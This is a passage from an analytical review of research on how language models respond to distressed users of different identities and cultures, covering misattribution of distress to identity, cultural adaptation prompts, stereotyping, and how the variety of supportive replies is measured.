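| Latino | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| Majority identities, average | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No added sentence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini attributed their distress to their being immigrants in 14% of replies to suicidal posts and 34% of replies to self-harm posts, yet the models seldom offered them a specialised service. By contrast, the models rarely attributed Muslims' distress to their being Muslim, and offered them many resources. The models therefore treat marginalised groups differently, and seem to draw on different associations for each.

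Across all marginalised identities, the attribution rate was higher for the loneliness posts (5.8%), which are closest to everyday emotional support, than for the suicidal posts (1.9%). A reply to someone in danger may focus mostly on safety, which leaves less room to speculate about causes.

### How far to trust the labels

The researchers used an LLM, GPT-5 nano, to label whether each reply blamed the writer's identity. One of them checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 24 of the 25 that marked a reply as blaming identity and all 25 that marked a reply as not doing so.

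This is good evidence that most flagged replies contain an attribution, but weaker evidence that the judge finds them all. If 11% of the cleared replies contained an attribution, a sample of 25 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Because attribution is rare, missing it in even 2% of cleared replies could make the true figures noticeably higher than the published ones.

The judge also flags some replies wrongly. It flagged 1.7% of Gemini's replies to suicidal posts with no added sentence, where the writer had disclosed no identity to blame. A gap of half a percentage point in one of the other models may therefore reflect judge errors. The gaps for Gemini and Qwen are too large for such errors to explain, unless the judge wrongly flags replies to marginalised writers more often.

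### What the extra sentence replaced

Goel and colleagues publish several pairs of replies, in each of which the same model answers the same post twice. The writer of one post had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts, was struggling not to self-harm after surgery, and was worried about rent and their relationship.

When the post began "I'm White", the model listed the surgery, the depression and "the added stress of financial worries and relationship difficulties". When the post began "I'm an immigrant", the list was almost the same but ended with "the added stress of your immigration status and relationship challenges".

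The second reply replaces a worry the writer expressed with one they didn't. If the model then offered practical help, it might suggest an immigration lawyer to somebody who needed help with rent. The writer would have to correct the model before getting useful help, at a time when explaining anything might be hard. Because the reply sounds sympathetic, a reader who hadn't seen the post would find nothing wrong with it.

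In another pair, the writer had supported all their friends, but nobody noticed when they needed support. The model first attributed this to one-sided friendships. When the writer added "I'm Black", it described an expectation that Black people be the strong or happy ones in a group. Goel and colleagues point out that EPITOME would count such an explanation as an interpretation, so part of any increase in measured empathy towards marginalised users could come from replies like this.

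### The same habit in ChatGPT

A smaller study that Goel and colleagues cite found similar replies in a consumer app. Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, took 50 questions about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups from a counselling site. In March 2026 they sent each question to ChatGPT 5.3 in three versions: with no identity stated, with the writer identified as straight, and with the writer identified as, for example, gay, lesbian or transgender. They sent each version three times, which produced 450 replies.

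ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical guidance was broadly similar across the versions. But it mentioned the identity of LGBTQIA+ writers for 39 of the 50 questions and the identity of straight writers for only two. For nine questions, the researchers judged that it gave LGBTQIA+ identity more attention than the question called for. ChatGPT told a gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh that many gay men use humour "as a social shield". The researchers classed two replies as discriminatory. In one, ChatGPT told a gay man depressed by chronic pain not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

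The researchers counted a question if any of its three replies showed the behaviour, so the rate per reply is lower. If the three replies were independent, unnecessary attention to identity in 18% of questions would mean about 6% of replies:

$$1-(1-0.18)^{1/3} \approx 0.064$$

If the same questions caused the problem every time, the rate would be 18%. Even the lower figure exceeds the rate Goel and colleagues found for gay writers across their six models, although "unnecessary attention" is a broader category than distress attribution.

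One woman asked whether the voices in her head would stop and whether her medication could be causing them. ChatGPT answered as if she had said she was bisexual, although she had not mentioned her sexuality. The reply would have suited a version of the question that included such a statement, so the cause may be a recording mistake or the app's memory of earlier chats.

### From a fact about a group to a claim about a person

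Goel and colleagues call this pattern "compassionate othering", a term from research on doctors in training. Othering means treating people as outsiders because of one characteristic, which then seems to explain everything about them. *Compassionate Othering* (Bauer, Wienke and Führer, 2024) found othering in sympathetic stories, although the word usually suggests hostility.

In one study, German medical students finished a story about a 22-year-old man with abdominal pain. In one version, the man had fled to Germany a year earlier, while the other gave no further details about him. The students who wrote about the refugee portrayed him kindly, and the medical students in their stories were twice as likely to be warm towards him. But when they gave his pain a psychological cause, it was always his flight or his difficulties as a refugee. For the other patient, the psychological cause was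 always stress at work, school or university.

The refugee group included only six such diagnoses, and the students had to invent a cause because the opening gave none. The models had less reason to invent one, since the writer in the immigration example had already described what was wrong.

It is a mistake to treat a true statement about a group as information about one member. Many immigrants do suffer because of their legal status, but one who doesn't mention it is less likely to be worried about it, and the model doesn't account for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 immigrants in distress worry about their status, and that 20 of those 30 would mention it when describing their troubles. Of the 80 who don't mention it, only 10 have the worry, so a model that named immigration status anyway would be right one time in eight.

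### When naming identity could help

There are also good reasons for a model to mention how a user's identity may relate to their distress. Discrimination harms mental health, and people don't always recognise it as a cause of their own distress or feel able to raise it. A lesbian woman who has been lonely since leaving hospital may be relieved to read that feeling misunderstood can make loneliness worse. ChatGPT wrote something close to this in the study by Callihoo and colleagues. A model that never mentioned such causes could leave people thinking their difficulties were entirely personal.

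The audits can't show how often an attribution would have been correct. Goel and colleagues added the identities themselves, so they had no real immigrant's account to check. They stress that an explanation the post doesn't support may still be true, and that they didn't measure how users would react to such an explanation.

Opening a message with the writer's identity may also have encouraged models to blame that identity for the writer's distress. People tend to mention what they think is relevant, so a listener might reasonably wonder why someone began a message about suicide with "I'm an immigrant". But "I'm a student" appeared in the same place, and no model blamed being a student or a teacher in more than 1.4% of replies, even though students often suffer from stress over exams and money. Relevance may explain why a model notices the identity, but it doesn't justify blaming it instead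 of the worries the writer described.

A question such as "Has being an immigrant made any of this harder?" would meet both concerns, because the person can say yes or easily say no. Goel and colleagues recommend this sort of clarification. It is also standard in culturally informed care, where clinicians ask patients how they explain the problem themselves. However, the judge's labels don't separate tentative suggestions from firm claims, so the published rates probably include some replies that were fairly close to asking.

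### The clinician-written prompt

The researchers developed the audit's second prompt with a clinician on their team. It gave models detailed instructions for handling risk. Each model first had to decide silently whether a post showed a crisis, an elevated risk or neither. In a crisis, it had to express concern, briefly acknowledge the distress, give emergency contacts and ask whether the person was safe, all in under about 150 words. The prompt ruled out general advice, coping exercises and explanations of psychology.

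It worked well on most measures. Models gave crisis resources in 93–100% of replies. The share of replies with at least one risk on a 29-item checklist fell to 1–5%, from between 11% (Gemini) and 61% (MedGemma) under the first prompt. Distress attribution for marginalised identities fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. For immigrants who wrote to Gemini about suicidal thoughts, it fell from 14.4% to 0.3%.

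Disabled writers benefited less than average. On the suicidal posts, Qwen attributed disabled writers' distress to their disability in 3.4% of replies under the first prompt and 2.8% under the second. MedGemma's rate rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

The prompt contains no instruction about identity, so it probably reduced attribution by leaving little room for explanations of any kind. The models also engaged less with identity in general, so a user who wanted it taken into account would have been less likely to get that. A short safety message suits an emergency, but it would be a poor reply to the person who failed an exam. To find out whether a model can tell a relevant identity from an irrelevant one, researchers would need to test a prompt that allows a full reply and asks the model to rely on the writer's own account.

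Gabriel and colleagues got their best result from the opposite approach, telling GPT-4 to use demographic information. The two remedies address different faults. Telling a model to consider race might correct a lack of warmth, but it could also make the model more likely to attribute distress to race. Neither study measured both outcomes under the same prompt, so a developer who fixed one fault couldn't assume that the other was unchanged.

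### Identity that users don't state

Most people don't state their identity when they message a chatbot, but it may be able to infer it from their earlier messages. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested whether models infer who a user is from an ordinary conversation and change their advice as a result. They used more than 34,000 real conversations from users who had described themselves in a survey, and added questions about salaries, law, medicine, benefits and politics to the end of each. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered the questions.

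The differences between groups were small. Across the statistically significant results, the salaries a model recommended to the two most distinct groups differed by at most $571, while the salaries it recommended in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most about 2.5 questions in 50.

Models also had trouble guessing users' characteristics. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to infer seven characteristics from a conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. GPT-4 had seemed much better at guessing race in the study by Gabriel and colleagues, but it could decline to answer, and some of the forum posts in that study stated the writer's identity.

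The topic of the conversation affected Gemma's salary recommendations more than the user's group did. Recommendations for two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,494 on average. The average difference was $1,508 when only the group differed and $1,678 when only the topic differed. A conversation about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and one about looking for a job led to lower ones.

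Some groups discuss certain topics more often than others do, so a model can treat groups unequally even if it has no information about who the user is. Younger people talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. A prompt telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics reduced the differences only for political questions, as would be expected if the models were mostly responding to the topic.

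After a conversation about managing relationships, models in the study were less likely to advise a user with a medical problem to see a doctor. Students, full-time workers and people in Africa had more of these conversations, while older and white users had fewer. The study didn't test comforting replies, but someone who tells a chatbot about a break-up and then mentions that they haven't slept for days might also be less likely to be told to see a doctor, whatever the model knows about their identity.

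## Adapting support to a culture without stereotyping

Knowing exactly where a user comes from doesn't determine how a model should use that information. For example, a 26-year-old woman might write, "My family is Mexican. I've got a job offer in another city, but my dad wants me to turn it down because my grandmother is ill. We argued, and he hasn't spoken to me for a week."

Suppose a Mexican woman has argued with her father about moving away for work. A model that ignores culture might answer, "You aren't responsible for your dad's feelings. Set a clear boundary and choose what makes you happy." If she has looked after her grandmother for years and dreads being away, this will sound callous. A model that relies on a stereotype of Mexican families might answer, "In Mexican culture family comes first, so you must feel guilty about leaving. Speak to your father respectfully and look for work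 nearer home." If she feels no guilt and is furious because nobody has asked her brother to help, this reply is no better. Another Mexican woman who had the same argument with her father might need the opposite advice.

### Do models know how cultures differ?

Adapting a reply requires some idea of how cultures differ, and models can get this wrong. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 people from an earlier survey, half European American and half Latin American. The people had rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Psychologists call emotions that tie a person to others, such as friendliness and guilt, "engaging", and those that assert a person's independence, such as pride and anger, "disengaging". The Latin Americans gave higher ratings to engaging emotions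 than to disengaging ones, and the European Americans did the reverse.

The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 32B. Each answered the survey 190 times as a European American, a Mexican and a Chilean, using Spanish for the last two. All six rated engaging emotions higher for both cultural groups, which matched the Latin Americans' pattern but reversed the European Americans'. The models missed a real difference between cultures, as GPT-4 did when it gave the same emotion for six countries in the examples from *CULEMO*. A stereotype of self-reliant Americans would have produced a different error. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference training may be responsible for the models' ratings, because it rewards models for sounding warm and agreeable, but they didn't test this.

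The models also used less of the scale than people did. The study measured this with the effective number of answers,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ratings at point $i$. A model that gave half its ratings as 4 and half as 5 would score 2, and one that used all six points equally would score 6. The models averaged 2.79 as European Americans, compared with 4.94 for the real ones, and about 3.3 as Mexicans, compared with 5.26. Their ratings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.72 on average) than with people's (0.47), so switching to another company's model would often bring the same mistakes.

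In a test involving Mexico and Chile, every model did better when the researchers asked the questions in English than when they asked them in Spanish. The score adds a point for each of eight human patterns a model reproduces and subtracts one for each it reverses. The models scored between 1 and 4 in Spanish and between 2 and 6 in English. Developers therefore can't assume that answering Latin American users in Spanish makes a model's replies suit them better. But the models were playing members of a culture, which is different from comforting them, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against using their averages as rules for how to treat anyone.

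*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) examined the advice that eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave in response to 600 forum questions about work, friends, relationships and family. In one condition, the model answered in one of twelve languages and its reply was then translated into English. In the other, it answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language. The persona replies contained more words about closeness and more positive language than the translated ones, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated them less concrete and less attentive to feelings and relationships. They also gave less help with working out what to do.

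For example, someone asked about a boyfriend who always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean reply suggested telling him that the criticism was meant to help the relationship. Writing in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested telling him to take responsibility instead of defending himself. No Korean speakers judged which was better, so the study shows only that the label changes the advice and that friendlier wording can accompany less careful support. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more stereotypical answers when the prompt named a culture than when it was just written in the local language.

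### Four ways to adapt a prompt

The most detailed test of cultural adaptation in emotional support uses CultureCare, a dataset that Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*. It contains 462 Reddit posts from people in distress: 110 Arabic, 141 Chinese, 119 German and 92 Jewish. Annotators from each culture marked the phrases that expressed distress and those that contained cultural information, such as references to strict parents or a rabbi.

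The basic prompt told a model to reply as a Reddit user. The researchers then tried four additions:

| Prompt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Cultural role-play | Tells the model to reply as someone from the poster's culture |
| Guidelines | Gives seven rules based on a test of counsellors' cross-cultural skills, such as respecting cultural differences |
| Annotations | Lists the phrases the annotators marked, with the intensity of the distress and the type of cultural information |
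| Combined | Uses all three, but leaves out the rules about differences between cultures |

An LLM judge, o3-mini, scored the replies from 1 to 5. The next table gives the average scores for cultural awareness. All five models date from 2024.

| Prompt | Aya Expanse 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 | 3.36 | 3.54 |
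| Cultural role-play | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
| Guidelines | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 | 3.53 | 3.85 |
| Annotations | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.78 |
| Combined | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 | 3.83 | 4.02 |

The combined prompt did best for every model. Role-play alone added 0.14 to 0.37 points, and its effect was uneven. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score on Arabic posts by 0.67 but slightly lowered it on German ones. Liu, Arnaout and colleagues say that role-play did worse than either the guidelines or the annotations, but on cultural awareness it beat both for three of the five models. However, four of the five models scored higher for emotional support with the guidelines alone than with the combined prompt.

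Two raters from each of the four cultures, recruited online, chose the best replies from the three smaller models, judging emotional support and cultural awareness separately. For cultural awareness, the combined prompt won in eight of the twelve pairings of culture and model, the annotations alone won in four, and role-play alone never won. Every winning prompt therefore included details that a person from the culture had picked out by hand. An ordinary chatbot would have to find such details itself, and the experiment didn't test whether it could.

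Two raters are also a very small sample of a culture, and they often disagreed with the LLM judge about how to rank the prompts. On the German posts, their cultural awareness rankings correlated negatively with the judge's for all three models.

Two psychologists separately evaluated 200 replies. They agreed that a model's reply would not add to the person's distress in 80% of cases, compared with 28% for the Reddit replies. They found a clear understanding of culture in 67% of the model replies and a partial one in another 31%. The figures are encouraging, but the psychologists compared adapted replies with Reddit comments, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the adaptation contributed. A polite reply from the same model without the adaptation might also have seemed safer than a Reddit comment.

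A similar approach has worked with somewhat newer models. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, combined expert-written examples with an instruction to reflect on the reply. In a language with little training data, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave better counselling advice with these prompts than with ordinary ones, according to scores from Grok 4 that psychologists checked.

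### What the cultural score rewards

The CultureCare judge used three criteria for cultural awareness: whether the reply shows understanding of the social and political system affecting the poster, shows knowledge of their culture, and puts the problem in its cultural context. Three of the four rules in the combined prompt tell the model to do these things, in almost the same words. Some of the prompt's advantage may therefore come from giving the model the judge's criteria.

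A model can follow all three rules and still say something false about the person. Liu, Arnaout and colleagues open their paper with the example of a 17-year-old from Sudan who has trouble with anger. He can't see a therapist because of the stigma, and thinks boxing might help. The unadapted model praised him for finding an outlet. The adapted model wrote, "In Arab cultures, men are expected to be stoic", and suggested talking to a trusted relative or friend.

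The paper presents the adapted reply as an example of cultural sensitivity, but in the excerpt from his post he mentions stigma around therapy, not stoicism. He may have heard all his life that men shouldn't show feelings, or his own father may show them openly. The reply also leaves out boxing, the one plan he proposed. The Reddit commenter encouraged him to try boxing and asked whether he could find a discreet therapist, which addressed the stigma he had described.

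Only one of the three criteria, knowledge, explicitly penalises stereotypes. It gives the lowest score to a reply with stereotypical assumptions, but it gives the same score to one that ignores culture entirely. The criterion for cultural context is more lenient. It gives 3 points to support that is generic but harmless, and allows 4 for a reply with "minor gaps or generalizations". A judge could reasonably score the reply about stoic men and a culturally neutral reply like this:

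| Criterion | Reply about stoic men | Neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political system | 4 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the culture | 2 | 3 |
| Cultural context | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.00 |

These scores are invented, but they fit the published instructions. The stereotyped reply loses a point for knowledge but still wins overall, because mentioning culture earns points under the other two criteria. In the human evaluations, neither the raters nor the psychologists were asked about stereotyping. One phrase given as a good example in the raters' instructions began "As someone from a similar cultural background". A model that writes this is inventing a background, as in one published reply where the model calls itself "a fellow Chinese person".

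A separate penalty for false generalisations would help only if the judge could recognise them. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a statement as a stereotype. When prompted in English about the United States, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that Americans don't recognise as stereotypes, and treated the rest as American stereotypes.

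The task was hard, because every statement was a stereotype somewhere, and the researchers had turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning. The result suggests that an LLM judge might notice a sweeping claim without knowing whether it is familiar in that culture. Knowing that would not be enough to judge the case of the boy from Sudan. Even if everyone in his town recognised the expectation that men be stoic, the judge would still need to check whether his post gave any sign that it affected him.

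### Stereotyping as a form of sameness

Stereotyping is a form of response homogeneity because everyone who shares a cultural label gets the same treatment. The replies can still look personalized because they differ between users with different labels.

Language models can flatten identity groups, portraying their members as more alike than they are. For *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson told four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to speak as members of 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. They ran the models in the summer of 2023 and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. On nearly every measure, the models' answers for a group varied less than those of its real members. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described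 the pain of others ignoring their pronouns. One non-binary participant gave a more complicated account, saying that they used both "he" and "they".

The models also tended to describe some groups as outsiders would. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A web page containing the words "a blind person" may well have a sighted author. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" often brought answers closer to what Black participants said, probably because names appear beside people's own writing more often than labels do.

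Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$$

where $p$ is how often an answer occurs in the data and $q$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose 70% of a group's members give one answer and 30% give another. A model that copies these proportions has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives the common answer 95% of the time has a loss of 0.93. The objective therefore favours keeping the minority view. Flattening could still arise if web pages about a group repeat the same few themes, or if later training narrows the answers, as typicality bias would. All four models had gone through some later training, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

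Making the models' word choice more random didn't solve the problem. At the highest setting the researchers tried, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers still covered a narrower range of meanings than people's.

Flattening can also escape a researcher who measures only how varied a model's replies are overall. For any feature $Y$ of a reply, such as how much it emphasises family duty on a scale from 0 to 10, the total variance splits into two parts:

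$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid G)]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid G])}_{\text{between groups}}$$

Here $G$ is the person's group. In the invented example below, two Mexican and two Norwegian users each need a different emphasis on family duty, and three models reply to them.

| | Mexican users | Norwegian users | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total |
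|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each user needs | 3 and 9 | 2 and 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Stock model | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotyping model | 8 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Model that responds to the person | 3 and 9 | 2 and 6 | 6.5 | 1 | 7.5 |

The stereotyping model gives the most varied replies of the three, but it treats the two Mexican users alike, as a stock reply would. It also amplifies stereotypes by exaggerating a small difference between the groups. Adding more facts about Mexico to the prompt wouldn't help it distinguish the two users, because it needs information about each person.

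### Asking people to explain their own trouble

Clinicians have argued for decades about how to adapt care to a patient's culture without stereotyping. Their usual term is cultural competence, the ability to recognise cultural influences on a patient's care and respond to them sensitively. In *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Kleinman and Benson (2006) complain that training often reduces it to lists of what patients from each ethnic group believe. They describe a Mexican man in California who rarely brought his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The staff assumed that his culture gave him a different understanding of the illness. He understood HIV and its treatment very well, but his low-paid job driving a bus, often at night, left him no time for the appointments.

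Kleinman and Benson recommend asking for the patient's explanatory model, their own account of what is wrong, what caused it and what they fear. The clinician asks "What do you call this problem?", not "What do Mexicans call this problem?" The clinician also asks whether ethnicity matters to the patient and what is most at stake for them.

Asking can reveal that culture does matter. Another of their patients, a student from Beijing, had stopped treatment for anxiety and depression. One of her cousins was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and the stigma in her family was so strong that she couldn't accept a psychiatric diagnosis. She said that doctors in China would call her condition neurasthenia, or a problem related to stress, and her clinicians used that name when they resumed contact with her. They might have learned about the stigma from a list of Chinese beliefs, but not about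 her cousin's illness.

Psychiatrists can ask about a patient's culture using the Cultural Formulation Interview, a standard set of 16 open questions in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual that takes about 20 minutes. Clinicians can use it with anyone, so they don't have to guess whose culture is worth asking about. *What information did the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interviews provide* (2024) describes its use with 62 native Swedish speakers in Stockholm, whose answers about identity mostly concerned their social position and a sense of having failed socially.

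The interview may not prevent stereotyping. In *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, a review for the European Psychiatric Association, Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues (2026) note that clinicians may apply something they learned from one patient to the next patient from the same background. They recommend cultural humility, which means that clinicians keep questioning their own assumptions and treat patients as experts on their own experience.

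Clinicians also struggle to use the answers. Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar (2026), in *Culture hidden in plain sight*, reviewed the experiences of 128 clinicians in nine countries. The interview helped them to build rapport and understand their patients, but many didn't recognise family obligations or money worries as cultural, or were unsure how to use them in planning treatment. Once a supporter has asked, cultural knowledge can therefore still help them to understand the answer. Models are trained on a great deal of text about most cultures, so they may be better suited to this than to guessing in advance, although none of these studies tested it.

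A chatbot can't put 16 questions to someone who has just had a row with their father, and some models from 2026 already ask too many. One or two would often be enough. The woman with the job offer could be asked, "What worries you most about going, and what worries you most about staying?" She could then talk about her grandmother, her brother or something nobody would have guessed, without having to explain Mexico. The question also doesn't single out her identity, as asking whether her background has made things harder would. A model can instead adapt its reply to the person's cultural label. In an example from *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, a woman from a Confucian culture got a more culturally grounded reply and a man from an English-speaking culture got a more practical one, although the experience was the same. In distress attribution, the model goes further and supplies a cause that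 it could have asked about.

CultureCare would probably score such a question too low, because it rates a single reply and rewards knowledge and practical steps. The benefit of asking comes in the next reply. A better test would use pairs of seekers who share a nationality and open with the same message, but who want different things and say so when asked. The model's second replies to the two seekers should differ if it relies on their answers rather than their nationality.

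## What the measurements capture and miss

That test depends on deciding whether two replies really differ, and the answer changes with what the researcher counts. Suppose two models reply to the person who failed the accounting exam:

| Tactic | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | "You've failed this exam twice." | "That second attempt went badly." |
| Validation | "Anyone would feel crushed." | "Most people would feel upset." |
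| Advice | "Email your tutor tomorrow." | "Try studying with a friend." |
| Reappraisal | "One result doesn't define you." | "Careers survive worse." |

The replies have only "would" and "feel" in common, but they make the same four moves in the same order.

### From words to moves

The best-known measure of variety in wording is distinct-n, which Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They wanted to stop chat models from answering so many messages with "I don't know". In its common form, the score is

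$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Each of the two invented replies has 18 words and therefore 17 pairs of neighbouring words. Only "would feel" occurs twice, so 33 of the 34 pairs are different and distinct-2 is 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Applied to the tactics instead of the words, the same formula gives 0.5, the lowest possible score for two sequences of four different tactics, because the second reply repeats all three pairs of neighbouring tactics in the first.

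Self-BLEU, from *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), measures overlap instead. BLEU, a machine translation score, combines the shares of a text's words and short word sequences that also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each reply against the others and averages the results, so a high score means little variety. The invented replies have no three-word sequence in common, so their self-BLEU in the usual four-word version is zero.

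Sentence structure can repeat even when the words differ. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for recurring sequences. By this method, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same pattern. Such patterns appeared in 95.8–97.8% of the film summaries written by OLMo 7B, an open model, however randomly the researchers set it to choose words.

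To compare meaning, researchers usually turn each reply into an embedding and average the similarity of every pair:

$$\text{average similarity} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

Here $k$ is the number of replies and $u_i$ is the embedding of reply $i$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The invented replies would probably score fairly high, though partly because both are about an exam.

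In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Tevet and Berant tested whether diversity scores detect differences in content. They asked crowdworkers to write sets of differently worded responses, some with varied content and some with similar content. One of the similar sets replied to someone asking what they had missed in the first 20 minutes, and it included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Distinct-n couldn't separate the two kinds of set. Embedding measures did better, and human raters did best. Making a model's word choice more random mainly changed the form of its responses.

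None of these scores shows what a phrase does for the seeker. Identifying that requires labeling tactics or strategies, which is slower and less reliable than counting words.

### Why variety needs a quality check

A reply can be unusual because it is bad. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, shuffled the words in some sentences and had models write other, nonsensical sentences. Measures based on wording still tended to give both kinds high diversity scores.

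Random support would also score well on repetition. A program that picked one of the ten empathic tactics at random for each turn would have a stickiness of about 0.10, well below the 0.27 for people in the Lend-an-Ear conversations. But it might ask what had happened just after the seeker had explained it. One system that Bai and colleagues trained produced 754 different sequences of strategies, compared with 193 in the human data. It matched the human sequence in 2.21% of turns, the lowest rate of any system they tested. Some of its unusual sequences may have been good support, but we can't tell which from the number of sequences.

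People also confuse variety with quality. Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that raters gave low diversity scores to sets of varied but poor responses. They therefore had raters judge quality first, then told them to ignore it when scoring diversity.

A measure of how specific a reply is might seem to solve the problem. When choosing between candidate replies, Li and colleagues favoured those that were likely after the particular message but unlikely in general. In its simplest form, the score for reply $r$ to message $m$ is

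$$\log\frac{P(r\mid m)}{P(r)}$$

Stock comfort scores close to zero, because it is about as likely after one sad message as after another. An irrelevant reply also gets a low score. But a stereotype such as "Nigerian families often expect a great deal of their children" would get a high score, because it is far more likely after a message from a Nigerian. If its probability were 1 in 1,000 after that message and 1 in 100,000 overall, the score would be 4.6. A quality check therefore has to test whether the reply fits the seeker's account as well as the words of the message.

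### Longer replies and more moves

Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because writers run out of new words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this by dividing the number of different words, $N$, by the number expected if someone drew $C$ words at random from a vocabulary of $V$:

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

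The reply lengths that Zhan and colleagues report show the size of the problem. The last column gives the distinct-1 score each supporter would get by drawing words at random from the same vocabulary of 30,522.

| Supporter | Words per turn | Words in 315 turns | Distinct-1 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.6 | 6,489 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 75.0 | 23,625 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on quality alone | 205.0 | 64,575 | 0.42 |

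People would look more than twice as varied as the trained model, even though all three chose words in the same way. The correction removes this difference, but it assumes that every word is equally likely, which is never true of real language. Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that the corrected score still fell as texts got longer in Twitter data.

Another method is to cut every text to the same length, which *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) tried with news summaries. For comforting replies, this would introduce a new bias by keeping the opening, where models most often paraphrase and validate, and removing whatever varied later. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) uses a better method, ranking each text only against others with the same number of words.

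Reply lengths can also be uniform. In the template research by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the standard deviation of length was 141 words for freelancers' replies and 99 for Reddit comments, but only 8 for GPT-4o's replies. Correcting for length would hide this difference, so researchers should report the variation in length separately.

The number of moves affects tactic measures much as it affects stickiness. Even distinct-2 becomes useless for tactics in a large sample. Ten tactics allow only 100 different ordered pairs, while a thousand replies with seven tactics each contain 6,000 pairs in total, so the score must be below 0.02 whoever wrote the replies.

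### Which people, and whose answer?

A model that never talks about itself differs greatly from the Reddit commenters, who often did, but much less from the freelancers. Whether a model seems to use too many tactics also depends on which group it is compared with. GPT-4o averaged 11.3 tactics per reply, far more than the commenters' 7.2 but fewer than the freelancers' 12.2.

Whose replies a model's should be compared with depends on the research question. Replies from friends and forum users, including unkind ones, show what a person might receive without a chatbot. Trained peers are a fairer standard for a model that offers peer support, and clinicians for one that offers therapy. Crowdworkers are convenient, but a difference between their replies and a model's doesn't by itself show that the model is worse.

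Even within one group, competent people would make different choices. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, 50 of 100 good supporters would ask a question, 30 would reflect the seeker's feelings and 20 would offer reassurance. A dataset such as ESConv records the choice of only one. A model that always asked a question would match that label half the time. A model that chose in the same proportions as the supporters would match it less often:

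$$0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$$

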